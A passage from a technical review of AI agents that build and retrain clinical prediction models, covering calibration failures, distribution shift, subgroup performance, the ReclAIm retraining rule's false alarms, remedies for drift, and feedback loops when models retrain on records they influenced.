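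| The AI Scientist v2 | 0.467 | 0.072 | 33 of 45 |

Codex and Autoresearch beat the simple models on 14 of the 15 tasks, but their calibration error was about three times that of the simple models. It was close to that of model B in the example. The main score did not reflect this. On the readmission task, two submissions had AUROCs of 0.670 and 0.671 but calibration errors of 0.006 and 0.154.

### Where the wrong risks came from

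Two practices accounted for 93% of the extra calibration error but occurred in fewer than a quarter of the valid runs. The other valid runs were, on average, nearly as well calibrated as the simple models.

The more damaging practice was submitting ranks as if they were risks. To combine several models, agents ranked the patients by each model's prediction and averaged the ranks on a scale from 0 to 1. This preserves the order, so AUROC does not fall, but the resulting numbers average about 0.5 however rare the event is. In the readmission task, only about 11% of hospital stays led to a readmission, so this method would produce a calibration error of at least 0.39. Agents used it in 14% of valid runs, and it accounted for 75% of the extra error.

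The other habit was correcting for a rare outcome without undoing the effect afterwards. When few patients have the event, engineers may give those patients more weight, duplicate their records, remove some of the other patients or create artificial cases. The model then learns that the event is more common than it is and predicts risks that are too high.

Human-built models have the same problem. *Tipping the Balance* (2026) retested published clinical prediction tasks and found that corrections for class imbalance at best barely changed AUROC and often made calibration much worse. The review *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026) reports a similar result for 1,566 models built from four health databases. Removing records to balance the data can be especially harmful. In *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, Liu (2026) tested this on five public datasets and found that it raised calibration error from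 0.008 to 0.395 in the one with the rarest outcome.

The usual remedy is recalibration, which adjusts the predicted risks to match the event rates in a separate set of cases. In Auto-MD-bench, runs that corrected for a rare outcome had a mean calibration error of 0.160 without recalibration and 0.008 with it. These were different runs on different tasks, so the difference may overstate the benefit. Liu found that one recalibration step removed the damage with almost no loss of AUROC, but *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* cites simulations in which recalibration did not always work. It seems safest not to correct for rarity unless there is a clear benefit, and to check the calibration either way.

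Some survival models also had good main scores despite errors. Eight of the 79 valid survival submissions mishandled data from patients whose follow-up had ended early, for instance by counting them as deaths, but all eight beat the simple model for their task.

### Another hospital or a later year

Five of the Auto-MD-bench tasks test models on a different patient population from the one they were trained on. The percentages below are scores on these tasks as a share of scores on similar tasks without the population change.

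| Change | Simple models | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer, from one patient cohort to a separate trial | 100% | 99% |
| Breast cancer, from diagnoses in 2010–2013 to 2014–2015 | 99% | 103% |
| Death in intensive care, at new hospitals | 99% | 100% |
| Sepsis, at a new hospital | 52% | 52% |
| Sepsis, at the same new hospital, with 500 labelled local patients added to the training data | 65% | 67% |

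The models' performance carried over well in three tasks and badly in the two sepsis tasks. One likely reason is that the intensive-care models were trained on data from many hospitals, whereas the sepsis models were trained mainly or entirely on data from one. The second hospital's patients may also be harder to predict, which could explain part of the sepsis drop because the comparison task tested the models on patients from both hospitals. Adding 500 local patients raised Codex's score from 0.231 to 0.299, but Autoresearch's fell slightly, from 0.268 to 0.253.

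Codex kept about the same share of its score as the simple models, so letting an agent build the model neither caused the problem nor solved it. The two research systems lost more, by eight or nine percentage points on average.

Reviews of conventionally built models show similarly mixed results. *Artificial intelligence models for predicting acute kidney injury* reports that AUROC often fell by 0.05 to 0.1 on patients from elsewhere, especially for models trained at a single centre. *Before Sepsis Strikes* covers 45 studies of sepsis after surgery. One model's AUROC dropped from 0.78 to 0.60 on outside patients, while another's barely changed, from 0.738 to 0.730. Only 15 of the studies tested their main model on independent or later data, and only nine analysed its calibration.

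Calibration can worsen even when AUROC changes little. *Risk prediction in people with acute myocardial infarction in England* tested models for heart attack patients on a second database of general-practice records. For one combined outcome within a year, AUROC fell slightly, from 0.763 to 0.748, but the calibration slope fell from 0.947 to 0.860. A slope below the ideal value of 1 means that predictions are too high for high-risk patients and too low for low-risk ones.

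Calibration can also fail when two hospitals are similar. *Predictors of 30-day hospitalization in patients with worsening heart failure* applied a model from one hospital to 127 patients at another with a similar readmission rate. AUROC fell from 0.73 to 0.65, and the predicted risks were generally too high. Only 29 of those patients were readmitted, so the figures are imprecise, but many hospitals may only be able to manage a small local check like this.

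### Groups of patients within the test set

An overall score can hide weak results for some patients. In the four Auto-MD-bench tasks on deaths in intensive care, the oldest third of patients had the lowest AUROC of any age group in every valid run. The gap in AUROC between the best and worst age groups averaged 0.065 to 0.084, depending on the task. At a hospital with mostly elderly patients, a model is therefore likely to perform worse than its overall score.

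The simple models had almost the same gaps, from 0.065 to 0.078, so the agents did not create them. Older patients in intensive care may also be harder to rank because more of them are seriously ill. If so, no choice of model would close the gap entirely. In a task based on a US health survey, the agents' models had a smaller age gap than the simple model, 0.158 against 0.222.

Zhou and colleagues compared subgroups only on how well the models ranked patients. A model could rank men and women equally well and still overestimate the risk for one of them, and this comparison would not reveal that error.

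### Do agents look for these problems without being told?

Agents produce better-calibrated models when asked to. Zhou and colleagues repeated the readmission task but asked for low calibration error as well as high AUROC. The number of runs with an explicit calibration step rose from one of 11 to ten of 11. Mean calibration error fell from 0.172 to 0.016, and AUROC stayed about the same. Most of the improvement came from the agents that had done worst. Autoresearch had a calibration error of 0.005 even without the extra instruction.

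Without such an instruction, agents rarely checked. Across all tasks, they calibrated their predictions in 2% to 22% of runs, depending on the agent, and compared results by age or sex in only six of the 168 valid runs. *Neurodata Without Boredom* (2026) similarly found that agents reusing neuroscience data were less likely than an experienced researcher to check their assumptions against several sources.

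Agents also seem to notice some things by themselves. In one of Zhao and colleagues' wrist-fracture tasks, only 425 training images had boxes marking the fracture, while 7,637 had just a yes-or-no label. This was not in the request, but the agent discovered it, trained a model on the marked images, used that model to draw boxes on most of the others, and trained again. The share of fractures found rose from 0.51 to 0.72. However, the standing instructions published with the revised study include a rule, marked as important, against using only the fully labelled images in such a case. If the agent already had that rule in April, it was not working entirely unprompted.

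In Auto-MD-bench, Codex and Autoresearch usually allowed for a change of population. On three of the tasks with outside patients, each agent did so in eight of nine runs, for example by choosing its model on data altered to resemble the new population. In one of those tasks, the agents had a strong hint because they were given labelled patients from the new hospital.

Switching Codex from Qwen3.8 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash also cut its calibration error from 0.086 to 0.029, about the level of the simple models, and hardly changed its main score. How often agents make this mistake with one language model is therefore a poor guide to how often agents in general make it.

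In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) report the most direct test of whether a language model can spot the chest drain by itself. They built a training set in which every patient with pneumothorax had a drain and nobody else did. They then broke down the internal activity of an imaging network into thousands of features, each responding to a visual pattern, and kept the 120 that best separated the two groups. Claude Opus 5.5 scored each feature on whether it was a misleading cue or evidence of pneumothorax. Without any drain labels, it picked out drains, heart-monitor leads, text markers and image borders as misleading cues.

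The researchers then penalised the model for relying on the selected features. The test set contained all four combinations of disease and drain, and the key measure was accuracy in the worst-scoring group. Ordinary training reached 33.3%, and training on balanced data reached 56.0%. Several versions penalised for relying on the features Claude had chosen matched or exceeded 56.0%.

The experiment relied partly on human knowledge. The researchers prompted Claude to look for medical equipment, which is a strong hint. They also used drain labels to choose a balanced set of images for working out what to penalise, and to pick the best settings. Each group in the test set had only 25 patients, and an accuracy of 56% is barely better than guessing. The result does suggest that a language model can recognise a likely shortcut when asked a general question about misleading cues that doesn't name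 the drain.

Developers can build such questions into an agent system. The AMID system of Liu and colleagues first records each image's hospital site, scanner and imaging protocol, where the data include them. These records could expose a model that has learned to recognise a scanner. But AMID's reviewer agent checks the validation procedure, the metric and the output files, and none of these checks would reject a pneumothorax model that relies on drains.

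Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment does not show that an agent can find unknown shortcuts. They note that many shortcuts come from differences between hospitals, imaging equipment or labelling habits that nobody has listed. Even when an agent correctly suspects a shortcut, confirming it requires suitable data. If every pneumothorax image in a hospital's collection shows a drain, testing on that collection cannot show how the model performs on pneumothorax patients who don't have a drain yet.

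## Does the agent retrain at the right time and for the right reason?

Clinical models may need updating when a hospital's patients or equipment change. The agents in *ReclAIm* recommend fine-tuning if any score falls by at least 5%, in relative terms, from the original test. This rule led them to retrain 8 of 18 models, but the data had not changed for most of those eight.

### The eight retrained models

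The largest falls and the changes in accuracy below come from the published scores.

| Model | How the data were split | Largest fall in any metric | Accuracy on test set | Accuracy on monitoring set | Accuracy after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain tumour, EfficientNet | at random | 5.4% | 96.5% | 96.1% | 96.4% |
| Brain tumour, InceptionV3 | at random | 9.8% | 96.7% | 92.5% | 95.8% |
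| Brain tumour, ResNet50 | at random | 5.2% | 95.3% | 93.6% | 96.4% |
| COVID-19, InceptionV3 | at random | 81.0% | 91.5% | 60.0% | 91.7% |
| Lung nodule, DenseNet121 | at random | 11.7% | 85.8% | 83.4% | 85.6% |
| Pneumonia, VGG16 | at random | 7.5% | 94.9% | 93.7% | 94.1% |
| Cardiomegaly, InceptionV3 | by time | 40.6% | 83.2% | 74.1% | 82.8% |
| Cardiomegaly, VGG16 | by time | 5.1% | 85.7% | 82.3% | 82.9% |

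For four of the five datasets, the developers randomly split the cases into development, monitoring and fine-tuning groups. A random split introduces no drift, because the monitoring images come from the same sources and period as the test images. Any gap between the monitoring and test scores must therefore come from chance or a software fault. Even so, the rule triggered retraining for 6 of the 14 models built on these datasets.

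The developers split only the cardiomegaly radiographs by time. They built the models on the earliest 40% of the images, left out the next 20% to make any drift stronger, and used the latest 40% for monitoring and fine-tuning. The rule triggered retraining for 2 of these 4 models. Four models are too few to distinguish 50% from 43%, so the experiments do not show that the rule responds to drift. *ReclAIm* acknowledges that the gaps in the randomly split experiments reflect sampling variability.

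Even the split by time may not have introduced drift. The radiographs come from MIMIC-CXR, a public collection that alters dates to protect patients' privacy. According to *ReclAIm*, the altered dates keep the images in order but spread the years 2011 to 2016 over a much wider range. However, the MIMIC databases normally shift each patient's dates by a different random amount, which preserves the order of one patient's scans but not the order of different patients. The developers kept one image per patient, so sorting by these dates probably produced something close to another random split. All four cardiomegaly models lost between 1.2 and 9.1 percentage points of accuracy, which could indicate some drift. But the models share the same test and monitoring images, so a chance difference between those two sets would affect all four.

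### How often chance alone triggers the rule

If a model's true recall stays at 0.90, and the test set and the monitoring set each contain 100 patients with the disease, each measured recall has a standard deviation of √(0.9 × 0.1 / 100) = 0.03. The difference between them has a standard deviation of √2 × 0.03 = 0.042. A relative fall of 5% from 0.90 is 0.045, or 1.06 standard deviations, and a fall at least that large would occur by chance about 14% of the time. If the rule checked six metrics that varied independently, the probability of at least one false alarm would be 1 − (1 − 0.144)⁶, or about 61%.

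The rule checks ten metrics when there are two classes and 13 when there are three, but only the recalls of different classes vary independently, because they concern different patients. F1 is calculated from precision and recall, and when the model puts a patient in the wrong class, it lowers the recall of the correct class and the precision of the wrong one. With two classes of 100 patients and a true recall of 0.90 in each, the chance of a false alarm is at least 1 − 0.856² = 27%, and probably not much higher, since the other metrics mostly fall together with one of the recalls. With three such classes, the minimum is 37%.

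The real risk also depends on how many patients the images come from. The brain tumour slices come from only 233 patients. If the developers' stated proportions apply to patients, the test set contained about 21 people and the monitoring set about 47. A model tends to get slices from one patient right or wrong together. Thirteen slices from one patient would carry about as much information as two independent cases if these errors had a correlation of 0.5. The scores for this dataset therefore vary more than they would if the slices were independent. The rule triggered retraining for three of the four models trained on this dataset.

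One of them was EfficientNet, whose macro F1 had risen from 0.956 to 0.960. Precision had fallen by 5.4% for one tumour type, while for another, recall had fallen by 5.2% and precision had risen by 11%. Gains don't count under the rule, so this mixture was classed as a decline. The cut-off can also be arbitrary. Recall for one class fell in all four pneumonia models, by 4.1%, 4.2%, 4.4% and 7.5%, and only the last model was retrained.

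A relative threshold also has different effects at high and low scores. When recall falls by 5% from 0.98, the share of missed cases more than triples, from 2% to 6.9%. A 5% fall from 0.60 raises that share only from 40% to 43%, and with 100 cases in each set, a fall that large happens by chance about a third of the time. The rule is therefore more likely to raise a false alarm when recall is already low, where a 5% fall matters less.

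A better rule would use one or two metrics chosen in advance and test whether the fall is larger than chance would explain. It would also need more data. A hospital would need about 650 patients with the disease in each set to have an 80% chance of detecting a real fall in recall from 0.90 to 0.855, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. At ten such patients a week, filling the monitoring set would take more than a year. A hospital that cannot wait that long has to accept either more false alarms or a rule that detects only larger falls.

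Simulation is another way to set the alarm level. Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, ran two commercial chest radiograph products on past images at two NHS trusts in Britain. For each finding, a chart accumulates evidence that the odds of a positive result have doubled or halved, after allowing for age and sex. The researchers simulated 5,000 sequences in which nothing had changed and chose an alarm level that about 5% of them would cross. This limits false alarms on one chart, but ten independent charts would have about a 40% chance of at least one. The charts need no labels because they track what the product reports, not whether it is right. Some of the researchers work for the company that supplies the monitoring platform.

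### A fall from 91.5% to 60.0%

The COVID-19 model built on InceptionV3 had a real problem, but retraining was probably the wrong response. Its accuracy fell from 91.5% on the test set to 60.0% on the monitoring set. It assigned nearly every image to one class, with a recall of 0.993 for that class and 0.175 for the other.

The problem must have been in this particular model or the way the software ran it, not in the monitoring images, because EfficientNet, ResNet50 and VGG16 scored 97.4%, 93.2% and 96.5% on the same images, all within two points of their test scores. The agents fine-tuned the model, and its accuracy rose to 91.7%. *ReclAIm* reports the discrepancy as resolved but does not identify a cause.

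Any explanation is therefore an inference. InceptionV3 also lost more accuracy than the other networks on the brain tumour and cardiomegaly data, although its accuracy rose slightly on the pneumonia data. This suggests a fault in how the tools handle InceptionV3.

One possible fault is a mismatch in how the network scales its input. In torchvision, a PyTorch library of image networks, InceptionV3 rescales its input if it is created with pretrained weights, but by default does not otherwise. If a training tool created the network with pretrained weights and the monitoring tool rebuilt it without them before loading the saved model, the model would receive images on a different scale from those it had learned on. If the fine-tuning tool rebuilt the network in the same way as the monitoring tool, further training would adapt the model to the new scale and the scores would recover. This would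 fit the published results, but nobody has checked it against the code. Other explanations are possible, such as loading a file saved at the wrong stage of training.

The system could narrow down the cause by using the monitoring tool to run the saved model on the original test images again. If accuracy was still 91.5%, the tool would be working and the developers could look for something unusual in the monitoring data. If it was close to 60%, the fault would be in the software. None of the 59 published prompts includes an instruction to run this test, although running a model on a monitoring set took only 17 seconds on average. In a hospital, an undiscovered software fault would also affect the next model of the same type, and the agent would retrain that one too.

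### Checking the retrained model

After fine-tuning, ReclAIm scores the new model on the same monitoring images that triggered the retraining. The developers kept these images out of the fine-tuning data, but the comparison is still biased in the new model's favour. ReclAIm retrains models that did unusually badly on these images, so a new version that makes different mistakes will tend to do better on them even if it is no better overall. A fair comparison would score both versions on a fresh set of labelled cases.

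Even with this advantage, two models gained little. The cardiomegaly VGG16 model had lost 3.4 points of accuracy and regained only 0.6. For the pneumonia VGG16 model, recall for the worst-affected class rose from 0.839 to 0.861, still 5.1% below the test-set figure of 0.907. By the published figures, the model would therefore trigger the rule again.

The developers did not fine-tune the ten models that passed the check. Extra training data might have improved those models just as much, in which case the rule did not identify the models that needed it.

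*ReclAIm* acknowledges that its experiments also did not test for forgetting, account for late labels or compare the agent with a conventional script. Scoring each fine-tuned model on its original test set would have been an easy way to check roughly for forgetting. A hospital would want that result before replacing a model, because the old kinds of cases usually keep arriving alongside the new ones.

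### Types of distribution shift

A fall in performance does not show what has changed. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy*, a review by Guan, Bates and Zhou (2025), distinguishes three types of shift. In the definitions below, X stands for the model's inputs, Y for the diagnosis or outcome, and P for how often each occurs.

- **Covariate shift:** P(X) changes, but the same inputs still imply the same diagnosis, so P(Y|X) does not. A hospital starts to see younger patients, for example, or buys a new scanner.
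- **Label shift**, or prevalence shift: P(Y) changes, but patients with the disease look the same as before, so P(X|Y) does not. This happens when a disease becomes more common during an outbreak.
- **Concept shift:** P(Y|X) changes, so the same inputs now imply something different. A new guideline may change who counts as having a disease, or a better treatment may lower the risk of death.

Label shift often needs no retraining, because a formula can correct the predicted risks. Guan and colleagues give the example of a sepsis model built at a hospital where 10% of patients have sepsis and used at one where 20% do. The odds of sepsis are 0.1/0.9 = 0.11 at the first hospital and 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 at the second, so the correction multiplies each patient's predicted odds by 0.25/0.11 = 2.25. A predicted risk of 30% (odds of 0.43) becomes 49% (odds of 0.96). The correction doesn't change the ranking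 of patients, so the AUROC stays the same.

ReclAIm's rule does not check calibration, so it could miss a model whose predicted risks become less accurate while it still ranks patients about as well as before. Guan and colleagues cite a study in which this happened to seven models for acute kidney injury over nine years.

Sometimes the patients and the disease stay the same and only the recorded data change. The review *Continuous assurance for AI-driven clinical decision support systems* lists new laboratory instruments as a typical cause of drift. Practitioners interviewed for *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* commonly reported problems with drift, and the study gives switched laboratory hardware as one possible cause. A file format can also affect a model's output. In *Considering the missing science of retraining and maintenance in medical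 artificial intelligence*, Ong, Struyven and colleagues (2026) exported the same retinal scan in three ways and ran a segmentation model on each version. The model outlined the layers correctly in one version, broke up the outline of the retina in another and missed a boundary in the third.

### Identifying the shift without labels

The wrong correction can make a model worse. Suppose a new scanner produces darker images, which cause a pneumonia model to flag twice as many patients. A program that corrects for label shift would treat the extra flags as a sign that pneumonia has become more common and raise everyone's predicted risk further.

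Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, developed a method that separates label shift from covariate shift without any new diagnoses:

1. The program compares new images with a reference set in two ways. It compares the clinical model's predictions, and it compares general image features from a separate network trained without diagnostic labels.
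2. If either comparison shows a significant difference, the program estimates the new prevalence from the model's predictions. It then resamples the reference set to match that prevalence.
3. It compares the image features again. If the difference has gone, the program reports label shift.
4. If the difference remains, covariate shift is present. The program then checks the predictions again. If they differed before the adjustment but no longer do, it reports both types of shift, and otherwise covariate shift alone.

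Detecting changes in the data requires comparing both the model's predictions and the features. In mammography tests with 250 examinations, comparing predictions detected only 25% of the changes in scanner mix, whereas nearly all the feature-based versions detected at least 80%. Comparing predictions worked better for changes in prevalence.

The full method identified label shift correctly in 85% of tests with 500 images and 95% with 1,000. For changes in scanner or image source, it averaged 89% correct with 500 images, or 250 mammography examinations. When both types of shift were present, it was correct in 85% of tests with 1,000 images. False alarms stayed near the intended 5% on most datasets but were somewhat more common on the mammography data.

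These results come from public datasets that the researchers resampled to create known shifts, so real changes may be harder to identify. The method cannot distinguish a new scanner from a new patient population, and it does not cover concept shift. It also has no category for software faults, so it would have misclassified the COVID-19 model's problem or missed it. Most importantly, a detected shift does not always reduce performance, so a hospital that retrained after every one would often do so for no benefit.

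*Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025), the largest hospital study among the recent work, used the records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals to predict death in hospital within two weeks. Two of the hospitals switched to a more sensitive troponin test, which detects heart damage. The monitoring program found no shift from this obvious change, but found shifts when another hospital changed how often it ordered two other blood tests. After those changes, AUROC fell by 0.12 for patients with respiratory disease.

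The choice of time period also affects whether a shift is detected. Subasri and colleagues found no overall shift for the COVID-19 pandemic, but a 14-day moving window revealed one in April 2020, during the first wave. Pooling data from several hospitals can also hide a local change. *Agent-Based Output Drift Detection for Breast Cancer Response Prediction* (2025) therefore gives each hospital its own monitoring agent and combines their signals centrally. The paper tests this approach only in a simulation.

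### Choosing a remedy

ReclAIm's comparison tool can recommend fine-tuning, attention to particular classes, further monitoring or no action. A hospital has more options than that:

| Remedy | When it fits |
|---|---|
| Wait and collect more cases | The fall could be chance, or there are too few new cases to train on |
| Recalibrate the predicted risks | The disease has become more or less common, and the model still ranks patients well |
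| Move the threshold | The model still ranks patients well, but the balance of missed cases and false alarms is wrong |
| Repair the input | A new instrument, unit, file format or image setting has changed the data |
| Roll back to the earlier version | The fall followed an update to the model or its software |
| Withdraw the model | It may be causing harm, and no quick repair is available |
| Retrain | The inputs now imply something different, or the model ranks new kinds of patient badly, and enough labelled cases exist |

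Waiting to retrain is often reasonable. In a study of 1.83 million hospital records from Maryland, cited by Guan and colleagues, models predicting death in hospital remained effective for more than a year after training. Even after a real shift, retraining too early means learning from too few cases. *When to Retrain after Drift* (2026) describes CALIPER, a program that checks whether enough data have arrived since the shift. On four general machine-learning datasets, using CALIPER matched or beat retraining with the best fixed amount of data. Waiting is dangerous, however, if the model has become as bad as the COVID-19 model.

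Recalibration needs much less data than retraining because it does not change the underlying model. Guan and colleagues cite two comparisons of ways to update clinical prediction models. In one, simple recalibration often did as well as more complex methods. In the other, it was enough in most cases, and only major shifts required full retraining. But recalibration cannot help a model that no longer ranks patients properly.

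Moving the classification threshold might have helped ReclAIm's cardiomegaly InceptionV3 model, whose recall fell from 0.870 to 0.517 for one class but rose from 0.794 to 0.955 for the other. Recall for the two classes moves in opposite directions when a model's predictions drift towards one class, and a new threshold can sometimes undo much of the damage. AUROC would have helped to show whether the model still ranked patients well, but the comparison tool's documentation does not list it among the scores the tool compares.

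**Repairing the input** was the natural response when the recorded values of LDH, a common blood test, shifted at Clalit Health Services in Israel. According to *A global log for medical AI* (2025), Clalit used a 48-variable model to decide which chronically ill patients nurses should follow up first, and its monitoring system detected the shift. The researchers then ran the model on data from June 2023 to September 2024, with and without a correction to the LDH values. They note that the same shift in a more important variable could have affected the final score, which suggests that this one had little effect. Retraining on the shifted values would have been an indirect fix, and the model would have needed another if the laboratory had later returned to the old scale. At one of the two NHS trusts in the FAMOS study, most of the unusual images also had quality problems that staff could correct.

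Finding such a cause requires records. The FAMOS platform kept raw monitoring data for only 30 days, and the researchers extracted the second hospital group's data too late, so they could not analyse that site's image quality or the product's outputs.

ReclAIm keeps the old model, so it can be rolled back. But the prototype has no version control linked to the models in use, so somebody would have to notice the problem and restore the old file by hand. Rolling back the model also doesn't help if the problem came from a change in other software. For example, Ong and colleagues describe an upgrade to a widely used eye-imaging platform that altered image resolution and segmentation results.

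Sometimes a model has to be switched off before anyone retrains it. According to Guan and colleagues, the University of Michigan Hospital switched off a sepsis alert in April 2020, after changes in its patients during the pandemic had caused spurious alerts. Switching it off stopped the false alarms faster than retraining could have, and gave staff time to work out what to do next.

Retraining is still important. In the Toronto study, updating the model when the program detected a shift worked better than updating it at fixed intervals, and better than leaving it unchanged during the pandemic. The best version trained on the previous 60 days of data, which allowed for late labels. Training for longer led to forgetting and overfitting. The study was a simulation on past records. The researchers also seem to have tuned these settings on the same period they used to compare the strategies, so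 a hospital should not expect to do as well with them.

More frequent retraining can improve performance, but it takes more work. *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2026) compared several policies over nine years of data, assigning a cost of five units to each retraining and one to each recalibration. Retraining every year gave a mean AUROC of 0.661 at a cost of 45, while acting only after drift gave 0.641 at a cost of 12. Yearly recalibration had a cost of 9 but gave only 0.608, and its results were unstable. The cost units are arbitrary, and for a clinical model most of the work would be labelling cases and validating each new version. Whether a gain of 0.02 in AUROC justifies several extra rounds of that work depends on what the model is for.

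Ong and colleagues conclude from their experience with two eye-scan models that the remedy should depend more on the extent and nature of the decline in performance than on its cause. One model had learned from healthy eyes and failed on diseased ones, and the other failed on scans from a different device. Retraining worked for both. But both failures were forms of covariate shift in which the model had never learned to handle the new images, so these cases are weak evidence about how to respond to a change in prevalence or a software fault. The cause clearly matters in their own example of the three file exports, where exporting the scan in the original format would avoid the error without any training.

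Finding the cause of a model's decline may be a better use of a language model than starting the fine-tuning, which a script can do. Guan and colleagues describe H-LLM, which uses a language model to propose reasons for the decline and recommend a matching remedy. In tests on healthcare and finance data, it raised fewer false alarms than traditional methods and adapted the models more successfully. ReclAIm's agents had access to useful clues about the COVID-19 model, including the scores of three other networks on the same images, but their instructions and tools led them to compare each model only with its own earlier scores.

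## What happens when a model is retrained on data it has influenced?

ReclAIm's developers retrained their models on archived images that the models had never affected. Once a hospital uses a model, however, its predictions influence what clinicians write in the record and whom they treat, and that record later supplies the labels used to check and retrain the model. Researchers described this loop years before agents could retrain a clinical model. In *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020) warned that clinicians who act on imperfect predictions change the data that come afterwards. In *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2021) pointed out that updating a risk score that already guides treatment can miscalibrate it.

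Depending on how a prediction affects the record, the loop can make a bad model look good or a good model look bad.

### When a wrong prediction becomes a label

Suppose a pneumonia model flags 120 radiographs, 80 of them correctly.

1. The model flags a radiograph of healthy lungs.
2. A busy radiologist accepts the flag and reports pneumonia.
3. Months later, a program takes the labels for a new training set from the written reports, so this radiograph counts as pneumonia.
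4. The retrained model learns that lungs like these show pneumonia and flags more of them.

If radiologists accept half of the 40 wrong flags, their reports will agree with 100 of the 120 flags. Measured precision will then be 83%, although the true figure is 67%, and a monitoring program would not detect the problem. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* notes that close agreement between a model and its users may reflect either appropriate reliance or overreliance. Telling them apart requires comparing the labels with an independent reading, such as the radiologist reference standard used in the crossover study *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026).

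A prediction can also bring about the outcome it predicts. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that offers ECMO, a machine that oxygenates blood outside the body, only to patients with at least a 10% predicted chance of survival. A model predicts a 9% chance for a patient with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant, so the patient doesn't get ECMO and dies. After several such deaths, the retrained model predicts a 0% chance of survival for such patients.

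Adam, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models*, simulated a similar loop with about 31,000 intensive-care records. Their model predicted death within 48 hours. They trained it on three years of data, updated it every year and tested each version on the following year's patients. They assumed the worst case, in which every false prediction of death leads clinicians to switch the patient to palliative care, and the patient dies.

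Wrong labels accumulate quickly under this assumption. If 100 of 1,000 patients would have died anyway and the model wrongly flags 20% of the other 900, the record will show 280 deaths, 180 of which the model caused. A false positive rate of 20% is plausible, since choosing the cut-off with the best F1 gave a rate of 19%. A cut-off with a slightly lower F1 reduced the rate to 9% and produced better models in the long run. At a rate of 20%, large neural networks deteriorated much more than logistic regression because they can fit the wrong labels more closely.

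Clinicians reject some wrong predictions, so the simulation randomly prevented half the errors from becoming labels. This helped more than expected. The model deteriorated less than one with a stricter cut-off that initially produced about as many wrong labels. Random correction removes some confident errors, whereas a stricter cut-off removes only borderline ones.

Frequent and infrequent updates did about equally well when each version trained on all the data collected so far. When each version trained only on a recent window, frequent updates did more harm, because wrong labels made up a larger share of the training data. This is a drawback of training on just the previous 60 days, as the best model in the Toronto study did. Recent data help a model keep up with changes in its patients, but the model has also influenced a larger share of them. ReclAIm fine-tunes on new images alone, so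 in a hospital every label in its retraining set could date from the period when the model was in use.

Generative models have a related problem when they train on AI-generated reports and images. *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability* (2026) lists keeping real clinical data during retraining as one of its minimum safety conditions.

Wrong labels are hard to find afterwards. Adam and colleagues tried three ways of identifying them, and on a credit-risk dataset none did better than chance. On the intensive-care data, the crude remedy of excluding every case the model had flagged from the retraining data worked best. A silent trial, in which the model runs but clinicians don't see its predictions, cannot reveal the problem because nobody acts on the errors.

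### When a correct warning looks wrong

Suppose a model flags 100 patients on a ward, 40 of whom would deteriorate without extra treatment. Clinicians treat all 100 and prevent 20 of the 40 deteriorations.

| | Nobody acts on the flags | Clinicians treat flagged patients |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients | 100 | 100 |
| Patients who deteriorate | 40 | 20 |
| Apparent false alarms | 60 | 80 |
| Measured precision | 40% | 20% |

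The model is as good as before, but the 20 patients it helped save now count as false alarms. A monitoring rule like ReclAIm's would detect a 50% relative fall and recommend retraining.

In the new data, only 20% of patients like these deteriorate, so a retrained model would learn that their risk is 20%. That is correct for patients who receive the treatment, but clinicians need to know the risk without it. If the hospital acts on risks above 30%, the retrained model would no longer flag these patients, they would not get the extra treatment, and 40% of them would deteriorate. Later retraining might detect the higher risk and restore the warnings, until successful treatment hides the risk again.

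Balcarcel and colleagues note that the models that lead to the most successful treatment may have the lowest measured accuracy.

This problem mainly affects models that predict future events. Treatment cannot change whether a radiograph taken yesterday showed pneumonia, so the problem would not affect most of the image classifiers that agents have built so far. Clinicians who trust these classifiers too much could still mislabel the data used to retrain them.

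### How large is the effect?

The most detailed simulation, by Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022) in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, gave alarming results. They used 130,000 intensive-care admissions from two hospital systems, in New York and Boston, and varied the share of correct warnings that lead clinicians to prevent the predicted event. In the retraining experiment, they divided the Boston data into ten periods and trained a model to predict death. They then relabelled as survivors the patients in the next period whom the model's warnings would have saved, and retrained the model.

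Performance fell after a single retraining, even when only 5% of correct warnings had prevented a death. AUROC dropped from 0.82 to 0.74. With the cut-off set to find 90% of deaths, specificity dropped from 0.44 to 0.27, so false alarms per 1,000 survivors rose from 560 to 730. The decline levelled off after two or three rounds of retraining. The retrained models tended to underestimate risk, as expected from the ward example.

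Prevented deaths may explain only part of this loss. To represent neglect, the simulation also took 1% of the patients whom the model had correctly predicted would survive and relabelled them as deaths. If 100 in every 1,000 patients die, a model with 90% sensitivity and 44% specificity correctly predicts 90 deaths and 396 survivals. At the lowest setting, preventing 5% of those 90 deaths changes four or five labels, and neglect changes about four more.

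The same problem can arise without retraining, when a hospital trains a new model on records that another model has influenced. In a second experiment, Vaid and colleagues simulated a model that warned of acute kidney injury, which can lead to death, and then trained a new model to predict death from the resulting records. When half of the correct kidney warnings prevented the injury, 185 of the 1,074 deaths disappeared from the training data. The new model's AUROC fell only from 0.86 to 0.83, but its specificity fell from 0.63 to 0.54. An agent that builds its first model from a hospital's archive could have this problem if other models were already in use there.

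The third experiment ran the kidney and death models side by side. When clinicians act on one prediction, the patient's condition changes and the other prediction may no longer apply. About 1% of the predictions became invalid if clinicians acted on 10% of correct warnings, and more than a quarter did if they acted on 75%.

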